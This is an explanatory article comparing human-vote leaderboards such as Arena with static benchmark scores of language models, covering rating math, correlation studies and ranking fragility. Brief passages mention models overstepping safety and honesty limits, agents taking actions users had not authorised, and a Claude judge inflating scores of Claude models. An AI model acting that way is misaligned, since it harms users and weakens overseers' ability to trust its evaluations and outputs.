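# Human-preference rankings and static benchmark scores of language models: where they agree, where they diverge, and why

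## What are preference rankings and static benchmarks, and how can they be compared?

Language models, which are programs that write text in answer to a prompt, are ranked in two main ways. A preference ranking orders models by the votes of people who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or automatic tests, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The best-known preference ranking comes from Arena, a public voting site that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Developers quote both kinds of result when they release a model, but the two do not always rank models in the same order.

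### From one vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types in their own question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not count, and the site draws a new pair after each vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across many different people, while a choice between two answers needs no rubric.

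Suppose the visitor asked for help with a letter and voted for A. The vote becomes one row in a table, which records the two models and the winner. Arena removes some of these rows. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for over-repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and another for conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). A third filter removes users whose voting looks statistically anomalous.

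The remaining rows go into the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every language model a single number, the rating R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 100 points above B, this comes to 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

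Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the fit puts A about 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. If voters do compare them and A wins only 60% of the time, no three ratings can reproduce all three results, so the fitted ratings are a compromise. A Bradley–Terry ranking therefore assumes that a single scale can describe voters' preferences.

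The site originally used the Elo system from chess, as described in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group that started the site. Elo updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight because chess players' skill changes over time. Chiang and colleagues moved to Bradley–Terry because it estimates ratings better from the same votes.

Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. Arena describes its own conversion, multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, as "purely cosmetic". (The 400 applies when the formula uses powers of ten, as above. The founders' paper uses powers of e, and with those the same 100 points would mean an expected win rate of 56%.) Ratings from separate fits therefore can't be compared directly. In the worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source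 code behind the boards, the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 1,124 points on a sample of votes from 2025. The leader of the live text board in November 2026 had 1,527, but the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure progress.

Each rating also has a 95% confidence interval. On Arena's text board in late 2026, the fourth-placed model was rated 1,507 ± 6, or between 1,501 and 1,513. Two models had intervals entirely above that range, and only ten, including the fourth-placed model, had intervals that reached 1,501 or higher. Its rank could therefore be anywhere from 3rd to 10th, a range that Arena (2026) calls the rank spread. Further down, a model from the research institute Ai2 had only 819 votes and a rank spread of 225th to 295th. New models always start with few votes, so Arena gives more weight to battles between pairs that appear rarely. This corrects an imbalance in the data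 but widens the intervals.

### The text board and its settings

Between April 2023 and January 2024, Chiang and colleagues collected about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on its text leaderboard alone. The company claims more than 82 million votes across all its products.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board on that date with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 55% of the votes against Muse Spark 1.2 and 51% against the second-placed model, which it led by 7 points. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, it would get 78%. Models several places apart near the top can therefore differ so little that hardly any individual user would notice.

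The default view, "Overall", combines all kinds of prompts. Filters narrow it to subsets such as eight occupational groups or the 5.5% of prompts that Arena classes as expert-level. The text board also appears to use style control by default. Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for the four features that LMSYS (2024) chose: answer length, markdown headers, bold and lists. The evidence for this default is indirect. In August 2025, Arena made an exception for its Search board and used the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, reasoning that style has different effects there.

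Arena's main board counts a tie as half a win for each model, so the "64% of votes" for a 100-point gap includes half of the ties. Votes of "both are bad" are counted the same way, so the rating doesn't show that neither answer was good. Arena also publishes a text board without ties. The leading models have roughly a quarter fewer votes there, and first and tenth place are 36 points apart instead of 29, because half-wins on the main board pull every pairing toward 50%.

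Since May 12, 2026, Arena has also collected votes by converting about a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user had been talking to one model, into battles between two random models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so it added a term for each bias to the fit. The new votes tend to involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, so ratings from 2024 and late 2026 reflect somewhat different uses.

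Besides the text board, Arena's *How It Works* lists boards for web development, vision, documents, search, and making and editing images and video. Two more recent ones, the Agent board (June 2026) and the Alignment Index (October 2026), are not preference rankings in the ordinary sense. They draw on signals, such as retries or actions the user had not authorised, from sessions in which a model carries out a task with tools.

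### Tests with an answer key

To build a static benchmark, its authors collect tasks, settle the correct answers and fix a marking procedure. An evaluator then gives every model the same prompts, extracts each answer and compares it with the key. Nobody has to like the answer. Five benchmarks come up again and again in comparisons with Arena:

- MMLU has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
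- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for a non-specialist with a search engine, and most published scores use a subset of 198 called Diamond.
- AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American school students, with 15 problems to a paper and a whole number from 0 to 999 as each answer.
- LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests, runs the model's program against hidden tests, and dates every problem so that an evaluator can keep to recent ones.
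- SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects; the model edits the code, and tests from the project decide whether the edit works.

Benchmark scores also have statistical uncertainty, even when it isn't reported. One more correct answer on a single AIME paper raises the score by almost seven percentage points. A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about three points, if we treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones.

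Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that static benchmarks are cheap and reproducible but considered them insufficient. They argued that closed questions miss the flexible back-and-forth of real use, and that test questions or answers may end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. They also argued that many complex tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no definitive right answer or none that is easy to establish. This last problem seems to me the only one that better benchmarks can't fully solve, since new questions can address contamination and longer tasks can reduce some of the rigidity.

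Voting also has gaps, since nothing in the procedure checks whether the preferred answer is true. The founders say their study covers helpfulness but overlooks safety, and that traffic from a chat page may not resemble business use. Conversations in their early data averaged 1.3 turns, too short to show how a model performs over a long work session. A benchmark such as SWE-bench partly tests this, but it gives no credit for explaining a code fix clearly.

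### Fixed prompts, judged answers

Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by asking whether the prompts are fixed or fresh, and whether an answer key or a preference decides the result. Their own examples fill all four boxes:

| | An answer key or tests decide | A preference decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Fresh prompts | Weekly Codeforces contests | Chatbot Arena |

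The top right box holds the LLM-judged chat benchmarks. Their prompts are open-ended and every model gets the same ones, as on a static benchmark, but a language model grades the answers instead of human voters. Arena-Hard and WildBench are later examples, and both take their prompts from real conversations. These benchmarks are appealing because a developer can get a result the same day, without waiting for thousands of people to vote.

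Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 as a judge with human judges, using battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students relabeled the battles, with time to check facts. GPT-4 agreed with the site's voters 75.6% of the time in both match-ups. The students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. In this test, GPT-4 agreed with the voters about as often as careful humans did. The test was small, though, and agreement is easiest when one model is clearly stronger, as in both of these pairs.

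The measured gap between two models also depends on the prompts. In another experiment in the same paper, a GPT-4-Turbo judge compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. Whoever picks the prompts for a fixed set can therefore make the same two models look far apart or nearly equal, and a vote-based rating likewise depends on what its users ask.

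### Many benchmarks in one number

A single benchmark separates models only over a limited range. Once most of them score near 100%, it can no longer tell them apart. A composite index gets around this by building one score per model from many benchmarks. The simplest way is a weighted average, which is how the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works. The research institute Epoch AI takes a more statistical route with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which in simplified form looks like this:

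expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

C is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these jointly from overlapping results, rather than setting the difficulties by hand. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Doing well on a hard benchmark raises a model's estimated capability more than doing well on an easy one, much as beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

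The scale is again arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch leaves out Elo-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Arena's ratings therefore do not feed into the ECI, so any agreement between the two does not come from shared votes. The index inherits the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Epoch warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and may publish only flattering results, and it runs its own evaluations partly to offset this selective reporting.

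### Measuring agreement

Two numbers describe how closely a pair of lists agree, and both run from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1. Pearson's correlation, r, works on the scores themselves. It takes each model's distance from the average on both measures, multiplies the two distances, adds up the products and divides by a term for the overall spread:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

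Spearman's correlation, ρ, does the same with places instead of scores. Without ties it reduces to a short formula, where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here are five invented models, in order of their benchmark scores:

| Model | Benchmark score | Benchmark place | Arena rating | Vote place | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
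| A | 90% | 1 | 1,490 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 80% | 2 | 1,500 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 70% | 3 | 1,480 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 1,300 | 5 | +1 |
| E | 50% | 5 | 1,310 | 4 | −1 |

The last column is the rank gap, a model's place in the preference ranking minus its place on the benchmark. A positive gap means that voters place the model lower than the benchmark does, and a negative gap means they place it higher. The squared gaps add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Pearson's r for the same models is higher, at 0.87, because D and E score far below the others on both measures. That distance raises r but doesn't affect ρ, which uses only the ranks, where D and E have swapped places.

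With only five models, a ρ of 0.8 is not strong evidence of close agreement, because shuffling five names at random gives 0.8 or higher one time in fifteen. The spread of ability among the models matters just as much. If only A, B and C are kept, ρ falls to 0.5, although no model's score or rating has changed. Statisticians call this restricted range. When the models in a sample are close in ability, small swaps in order have a larger effect on the correlation and lower it. A high correlation would therefore be much easier to get across the whole of Arena's text board, which has early 7-billion-parameter models at the bottom, than among the fifteen leaders, which are within 34 points of each other.

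The rank gap has a similar weakness. It depends on which models are compared, so both ranks have to come from the same set. A gap of +10 is very large among 20 models but may be noise among 400, given how wide some of the rank spreads are.

Entries also have to be matched carefully. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, at 1,503 points with a high reasoning setting and at 1,496 without it, and a benchmark result may belong to either version or to a third. The date of each score matters too, because scores change over time. Arena's ratings shift as votes come in, and Epoch refits its whole index when new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change slightly even when nobody has tested that model again.

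## How closely do the two rankings agree?

Human votes and benchmark scores give nearly the same ranking when models differ widely in ability. The agreement is much weaker among models released within a few months of each other, and there may be almost none among the current leaders. Most of that decline occurs because correlations weaken when the range of ability narrows. A correlation of 0.9 or 0.6 therefore means little unless the reader knows how many models it covers and how far apart they are in ability.

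### Correlations from 2026

The highest recent figure comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how far the language models tested in academic papers lag behind the best model available at the time. The audit measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To check this measure, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the ECI with Arena ratings for the 53 models that had both in April 2026. Pearson's r was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.96), and Spearman's ρ was 0.92. The audited papers date from 2022 to April 2026, so the 53 models probably cover several generations.

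Either ECI or Arena scores are adequate for estimating roughly how far behind the frontier the models tested in papers are. The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind the frontier. Among the roughly 64% of papers with Arena scores, the median lag was 94 points, a gap at which the leading model would be expected to win about 63% of votes against the tested model.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a lower figure. It compares the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with six other measures across 20 models. The index's rank correlation with Arena's ratings was 0.75, the lowest of the six, compared with 0.97 for GPQA Diamond. The comparison puts Arena at a slight disadvantage, because the index covers scientific reasoning and coding but doesn't include Arena's votes.

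The most current sample is also the narrowest. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, list the Artificial Analysis index and the style-controlled Arena text rating of 17 models as of October 22, 2026. Most of these models were only weeks old. Wu and colleagues publish the two columns without correlating them, but the calculation is simple:

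| Models | Range on the index | Range on Arena | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 11.6–57.6 | 1,352–1,517 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 15, without the two lowest on the index | 36.0–57.6 | 1,425–1,517 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The 6 above 50 on the index | 51.8–57.6 | 1,476–1,517 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Two weak models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Ultra, account for a good part of the 0.82 correlation. The uncertainty is large in every row. The 95% confidence interval for r is about 0.57 to 0.93 for all 17 models and 0.09 to 0.84 without those two, and six models are far too few to prove much. The index scores are for each model's highest reasoning setting, in which it works longest before answering, but the Arena scores may be for a different setting.

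Wu and colleagues' own test gives a fairer comparison than GPQA Diamond. In each of its 240 tasks, a model works in a small team where a teammate causes trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Code checks the outcome, and each model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone. Across the same 17 models, these scores correlate at 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis index and at 0.76 with Arena ratings. The test isn't part of the index, so overlap can't explain the higher correlation with the index. Shared subject matter might, since the test and the index both involve coding and long tasks with tools, which are a smaller part of what people ask on a chat site.

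### How well benchmarks agree with each other

A correlation of 0.75 is well below 0.92, but it is close to the typical correlation between two benchmarks. Epoch AI computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in a set of about 15, requiring at least five shared models per pair, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. There is little reason to expect votes on everyday chat to agree with a mathematics or coding test much more closely than benchmarks from different categories agree with each other.

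A composite index should do better than a single test because it averages out the quirks of its parts. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are inflated because each benchmark feeds into the index. Arena's correlation of 0.92 in the sample of 53 models is therefore impressive, since it is about as high as a typical component's even though the index doesn't use Arena votes. The correlations of 0.69 and 0.75 with the Artificial Analysis index are less impressive and would place Arena among the benchmarks that fit less closely, though still well within Epoch's range.

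### Why the spread of models matters so much

Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates can raise the correlations it reports between benchmarks. General ability has risen with training compute and release date, so models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch's data on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Another benchmark with a similar span will correlate highly with them almost regardless of its content. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough for real differences in ranking to show. Epoch adds in its newsletter that wide spans help explain some high correlations on time horizons and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though current models do differ on both.

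Statisticians have a formula for the effect of a restricted range:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full sample, r′ is the expected correlation in the narrower sample, and u is the standard deviation of ability in the narrower sample divided by that in the full sample. The formula assumes a linear relation with the same amount of scatter everywhere along the line.

Suppose that votes and a benchmark correlate at 0.85 across all models, and the comparison is then repeated on a group whose benchmark scores have only 30% of the spread. The expected correlation in that group is (0.85 × 0.3) / √(1 − 0.85² + 0.85² × 0.3²), or about 0.44. The correlation falls even though the voters and the test are the same, because the scatter around the line is as large as before while the scores cover a much narrower range.

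The 17 models from October 2026 fit this account quite well. Without the two weakest, the standard deviation of the index scores falls to 60% of its original value. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.66, and the actual correlation is 0.57. Among the top six models, the standard deviation is 19% of the original, and the formula predicts 0.27, compared with an actual 0.19. Both actual correlations are a bit lower than predicted, but in samples this small the difference could easily be chance. The low correlation among the top models is therefore roughly what we would expect if votes and tests were related in the same way across the whole range, and it gives no reason to think that they diverge specifically among strong models.

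The same arithmetic partly reconciles the studies of 2026 by showing that correlations of 0.93 and 0.57 don't contradict each other. A correlation of 0.93 in a broad sample should fall to about 0.79 in a sample with half the spread and 0.62 in one with 30% of it. The arithmetic can't settle how much of the difference comes from spread, because the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index are built differently and the studies don't place their models on a common scale of ability.

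The figure for the broad sample is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether votes and tests measure related things. Someone choosing between the six leading models needs the figure for those six, among which a high position on one list predicts very little about position on the other.

### Older studies and their samples

Three earlier studies also found broad agreement, but their samples are weaker evidence than they first appear. The largest by one measure, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), had people compare answers from four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The prompts ranged from minestrone recipes to code. The study covered 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, and involved 2,104 people. At least three paid annotators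 judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the results into 55 categories and correlated each with 160 benchmark scores.

Most pairs of human-rating categories and benchmarks correlated strongly. Two categories, help with language and open question answering, had no clear relation to most benchmarks. In three others, people's ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. These were safety, prompts designed to provoke dishonest answers, and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may overstep limits on safety and honesty more easily, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

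These correlations come from only four models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If test scores and human preference both rise with each increase in size, the two rankings are identical and ρ is exactly 1, whatever the test measures. Similarly, a negative correlation for safety that appears across many benchmarks may reflect a single trend, in which people's safety ratings fell as size increased while the benchmark scores rose.

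High correlations can also arise by chance when only four models are compared. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so a random order matches a given ranking perfectly one time in 24 and reaches a ρ of 0.8 or more one time in six. Pairing 160 benchmarks with 55 categories gives 8,800 correlations, of which about 370 would be perfect rank correlations by chance alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues then broke the whole table of correlations into its underlying dimensions and found three. They read the first as general ability and the others as subtler factors, including one for safety. But three is the most that four models allow. Each measure gives four numbers, one per model, and calculating a correlation subtracts their average, which leaves only three quantities free to vary. Adding benchmarks on the same four models would not raise this limit, so the finding can't show how many distinct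 abilities lie behind people's preferences.

They also tried to predict people's ratings from the benchmarks by fitting a linear formula to three of the models and testing it on the fourth. The predictions were close, but the formula was fitted using about 150 benchmark scores and only three models, and the researchers caution against reading much into a result from so small a sample. The study does establish that, within one family of models, scaling up improved most benchmark scores and most human ratings together.

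In *Project MPG*, Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024) evaluated more varied models, from small open ones such as Gemma 2 9B to OpenAI's o1-preview. They wanted to build a cheap stand-in for Arena from a small selection of mostly multiple-choice tests. For comparison, they also measured the correlation between MMLU and Arena's ratings, which was 0.77 for scores and 0.85 for ranks. Their reported significance levels imply that this comparison covered only 12 models, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 is wide, from about 0.36 to 0.93.

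The paper's own composite had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with Arena scores, well above MMLU's, but its rank correlation was only 0.69, well below MMLU's. The abstract of the later published version, *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (2025), mentions only the Pearson comparison, which favours the composite. A few models with scores far from the rest may have raised the Pearson correlation, as in the five-model example above.

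The last of the three studies offers a useful natural experiment, because it repeats one comparison in several languages. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, machine-translated five benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. They then compared the average scores of 17 open models, all under 100 billion parameters, with Arena ratings computed from votes in each language up to August 2024. They kept only languages with enough votes to tell at least half of the models' ranks apart:

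| Language | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Polish | 0.86 |
| Portuguese | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 0.78 |
| French | 0.75 |
| German | 0.74 |
| Italian | 0.67 |
| English | 0.62 |
| Czech | 0.43 |

English comes second from last, which is surprising, since the English tests needed no translation. Restricted range may partly explain this. Nearly every model handles English competently, whereas some manage other languages badly, so ability varies more in Polish than in English. Thellmann and colleagues found, for example, that Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, had the best English scores of its size class on MMLU and GSM8K but fell far behind in the other languages. Czech doesn't fit this explanation, though, and 17 models are too few for a fine ranking of languages. Even the confidence intervals for Czech and Polish overlap.

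### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Random error also lowers a correlation, because a measure that fluctuates can't agree fully with anything. Its reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models:

reliability = 1 − (standard error)² / (standard deviation of the scores)²

The correlation that an analyst observes is then the true one multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities:

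observed r = true r × √(reliability of votes × reliability of test)

If the true correlation were 0.90 and the reliabilities were 0.95 for the votes and 0.70 for the test, the observed correlation would be 0.90 × √(0.95 × 0.70), or about 0.73. This is also the median correlation Epoch found between pairs of benchmarks, so some of those pairs may be more closely related than they look.

A reliability of 0.70 is plausible for a single test. GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about three percentage points. If the scores of the models in a sample have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the test's reliability is 1 − 9/30.25, or 0.70. In a more varied group with a standard deviation of 15 points, it is 0.96. A less varied sample therefore reduces the measured agreement in two ways, by narrowing the range over which a trend can appear and by making each score a less reliable guide to which model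 is better.

Noise in the votes can explain little of the disagreement between the two rankings in the October 2026 sample. The ratings of the 15 closer-matched models have a standard deviation of 28 points. If each rating has a margin of error like the ±6 points of the fourth-placed model on the text board in late 2026, its standard error is about 3 points and the reliability of the ratings is about 0.99. A composite index is probably fairly reliable too, since it averages many tests.

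A narrow range of scores makes the scatter look larger but does not cause it. If both measures are precise, the scatter must come from mismatched versions of the same model or from real differences between what voters prefer and what tests measure. The size of the correlation does not show what those differences are.

### How secure is first place?

Sampling error matters most at the top of the leaderboard, where the gaps between models are about the size of the errors. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader in an older Arena dataset. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough to move first place from one version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-1106-preview) to the next (GPT-4-0125-preview).

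In both votes, the later version lost to a far weaker model. One user asked how to package Python classes and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, which is ranked 43rd according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The other asked for C++ project ideas and preferred the answer from a model ranked 45th. Such upsets have an outsized effect because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability, and fitting them requires lowering the favourite's rating.

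That dataset has about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes, too many to test one by one. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated each vote's influence on the ranking, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the change. According to The Decoder, changing the top model took the removal of 28 of 29,845 votes on Arena's Vision board and 61 of 24,469 on its Search board. The ranking from MT-Bench, an older set of 80 conversation prompts graded by experts, was much harder to change, requiring the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes. The researchers also tried the method on professional basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

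The team deliberately chose the two most damaging votes, and deleting two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. It barely affects the correlations above. If a benchmark and a preference ranking agreed perfectly on 20 models, swapping first and second place in one ranking would lower ρ by less than 0.002. The result does matter for announcements that a new model is "number one". The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as saying that a lead resting on two or three votes is no reason to expect the model to outperform its rivals consistently in use.

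How many votes would make such a lead secure? Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models directly:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the better model's share of the non-tied votes minus one half. The constant corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting the difference using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. A model that wins 56% of its votes has δ = 0.06 and needs about 731 votes, more than Lee considers typical for a pair on Arena. Halving δ quadruples the number of votes needed. By Lee's rule, confirming the 7-point lead at the top of the text board in November 2026 would take roughly 26,000 votes between those two models. Arena's fit also uses each model's results against all the others, so in practice it needs fewer head-to-head votes.

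Most pairs of models are much easier to tell apart. Among the Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes that Lee examined, the better model's median share of the votes was 82%, a margin of 0.32 over an even split. About 26 votes are enough to detect a margin that large. In 17.6% of the pairs, however, the better model won 60% of the votes or less. These close pairs need hundreds of votes or more, and Lee proves that allocating votes among prompts more cleverly can't help much when every kind of prompt is about equally informative. He concludes that comparisons are often inconclusive because there are too few votes, not because the models are equal.

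### When one number per model is too few

More votes can't fix a fault in the formula that turns them into ratings. That formula, the Bradley–Terry model, treats every pair of language models alike, whether they are unrelated or nearly identical. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes, cast from April 2023 to August 2024 and covering 129 models. They drew on an old result from choice theory. When two options are nearly the same, people compare them on the few details that differ and the better one wins quite consistently, while a choice between very different options depends more on taste.

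Voters compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and cast 7,797 decisive votes. The larger model won 64.7% of them, but the two models' results against the same other models implied that it would win only 60.3%. The gap between them was about 105 rating points based on the direct votes and 73 based on the votes against other models.

Bakshi and colleagues express the effect as a multiplier on the rating gap, with unrelated models set at 1. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. At 1.37, a predicted share of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Voters also called more ties between related models, with 44% of votes tied for two versions of the same model and 35% for unrelated models. Comparisons between near-copies therefore tend to produce either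 a tie or a fairly clear preference.

A smaller set of 135,634 votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, but the margins of error were wide. The effect shrinks when ties count as half a win for each model, as they do on Arena's main board. The three multipliers in the larger dataset then fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

Correcting the formula for this flaw hardly changed the leaderboard's order, so the flaw can't explain why votes and benchmarks rank models differently. The flaw matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new model improves on the old one. For that comparison, the published ratings tend to understate how often voters will choose the better version, and the direct votes between the two are a better guide.

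## Which benchmarks track human votes, and which do not?

Chat benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, such as WildBench, have usually ranked models most similarly to human voters. Agreement with the votes varies much more among tests with an answer key. In an experiment from October 2026, one set of science questions agreed well with the votes, while two mathematics contests showed almost no agreement. Most of these comparisons cover only nine to fifteen models, so small differences in agreement between benchmarks mean little.

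### The pattern in 2024

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, compared six benchmarks with Arena's ratings from English-language votes. They started with nine models, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B, and later added six newer ones:

| Benchmark | How it grades answers | ρ, 9 models | ρ, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | A language model judges | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench | A language model judges | 0.83 | 0.89 |
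| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | A language model judges | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MMLU | Answer key | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| GPQA | Answer key | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Average of six tests | −0.15 | 0.33 |

Nine models are too few to be sure of the apparently clear gap between judged benchmarks and those scored against answer keys. Nine unrelated pairs of ranks can produce a correlation of up to about 0.70 by chance (at the usual 5% level), so the correlations for GPQA and MMLU are compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one.

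Some of the figures probably cover fewer than nine models. For nine models without ties, a ρ of 0.857 would require the squared rank differences to sum to 17.1, which is impossible because they are whole numbers. A sum of 8 across seven models gives 0.857, so scores were probably missing for two of the nine. The chance threshold for seven models is about 0.79.

The pattern only partly held when Zhao and colleagues added the six newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena-Hard fell below MMLU, and GPQA rose to 0.63. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval still did well. The paper's own method, in which models debate each other and a committee of models judges them, reached 0.92 on both samples.

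Arena-Hard's creators report much closer agreement. According to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Arena-Hard had a ρ of 0.94 with Arena's English ratings across 20 leading models in April 2024. The same article advertises 89.1% "agreement" with Arena, which is easy to mistake for a correlation or for a share of votes. LMSYS computes it from pairs of models. It takes the pairs that Arena's confidence intervals separate, about 163 of the 190 possible pairs, and gives the benchmark:

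- +1 if it confidently puts the two models in the same order as Arena,
- −1 if it confidently puts them in the opposite order,
- 0 if its own confidence intervals overlap.

The average is the agreement score. A benchmark that orders every pair correctly but can confidently separate only half of them would score 50%. This is roughly what happened to MT-Bench, which had a ρ of 0.91 on the same 20 models but an agreement of 26.1%, because with 80 conversations its confidence intervals were too wide to separate most pairs. The agreement score is useful to a developer who needs a benchmark that can separate two similar models, but it mixes correct ordering with precision.

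The agreement also depends on the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, the agreement fell to 66.7% and ρ to 0.77. Claude 3 Opus was more lenient about small mistakes in code and mathematics, and it raised the scores of other Claude models.

### Which skills do votes reward?

The benchmarks with answer keys also differ a lot among themselves. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and looked for a few skills that could account for most of the differences in scores. They used factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for groups of tasks on which the same models do well. It describes each score as a sum over the skills:

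score on a task = Σ (model's level of the skill × task's loading on the skill) + remainder

The loading is the weight of a skill in a task, and the remainder is the part specific to that task. Eight skills reproduced most of the correlations between tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then proposed names for the skills based on the tasks with the highest loadings.

Thirteen of the 60 models also had Arena ratings. Across these, the plain average of the task scores had a ρ of 0.86 with Arena and the average of the eight skills had 0.73. A single task, the version of HotpotQA in which a model must combine facts from anywhere in Wikipedia, reached 0.97. Maimon and colleagues sort the skills into four groups by how they relate to the votes:

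| Relation to votes | Skills | Tasks with high loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | General language understanding; specialist question answering | Spotting paraphrases, medical exams |
| Overlooked | Precision and faithfulness to a source; graduate-level reasoning | Faithful summaries, GPQA |
| Dependent on what users ask | Long documents; following instructions; social and ethical judgment | Summaries of news articles |
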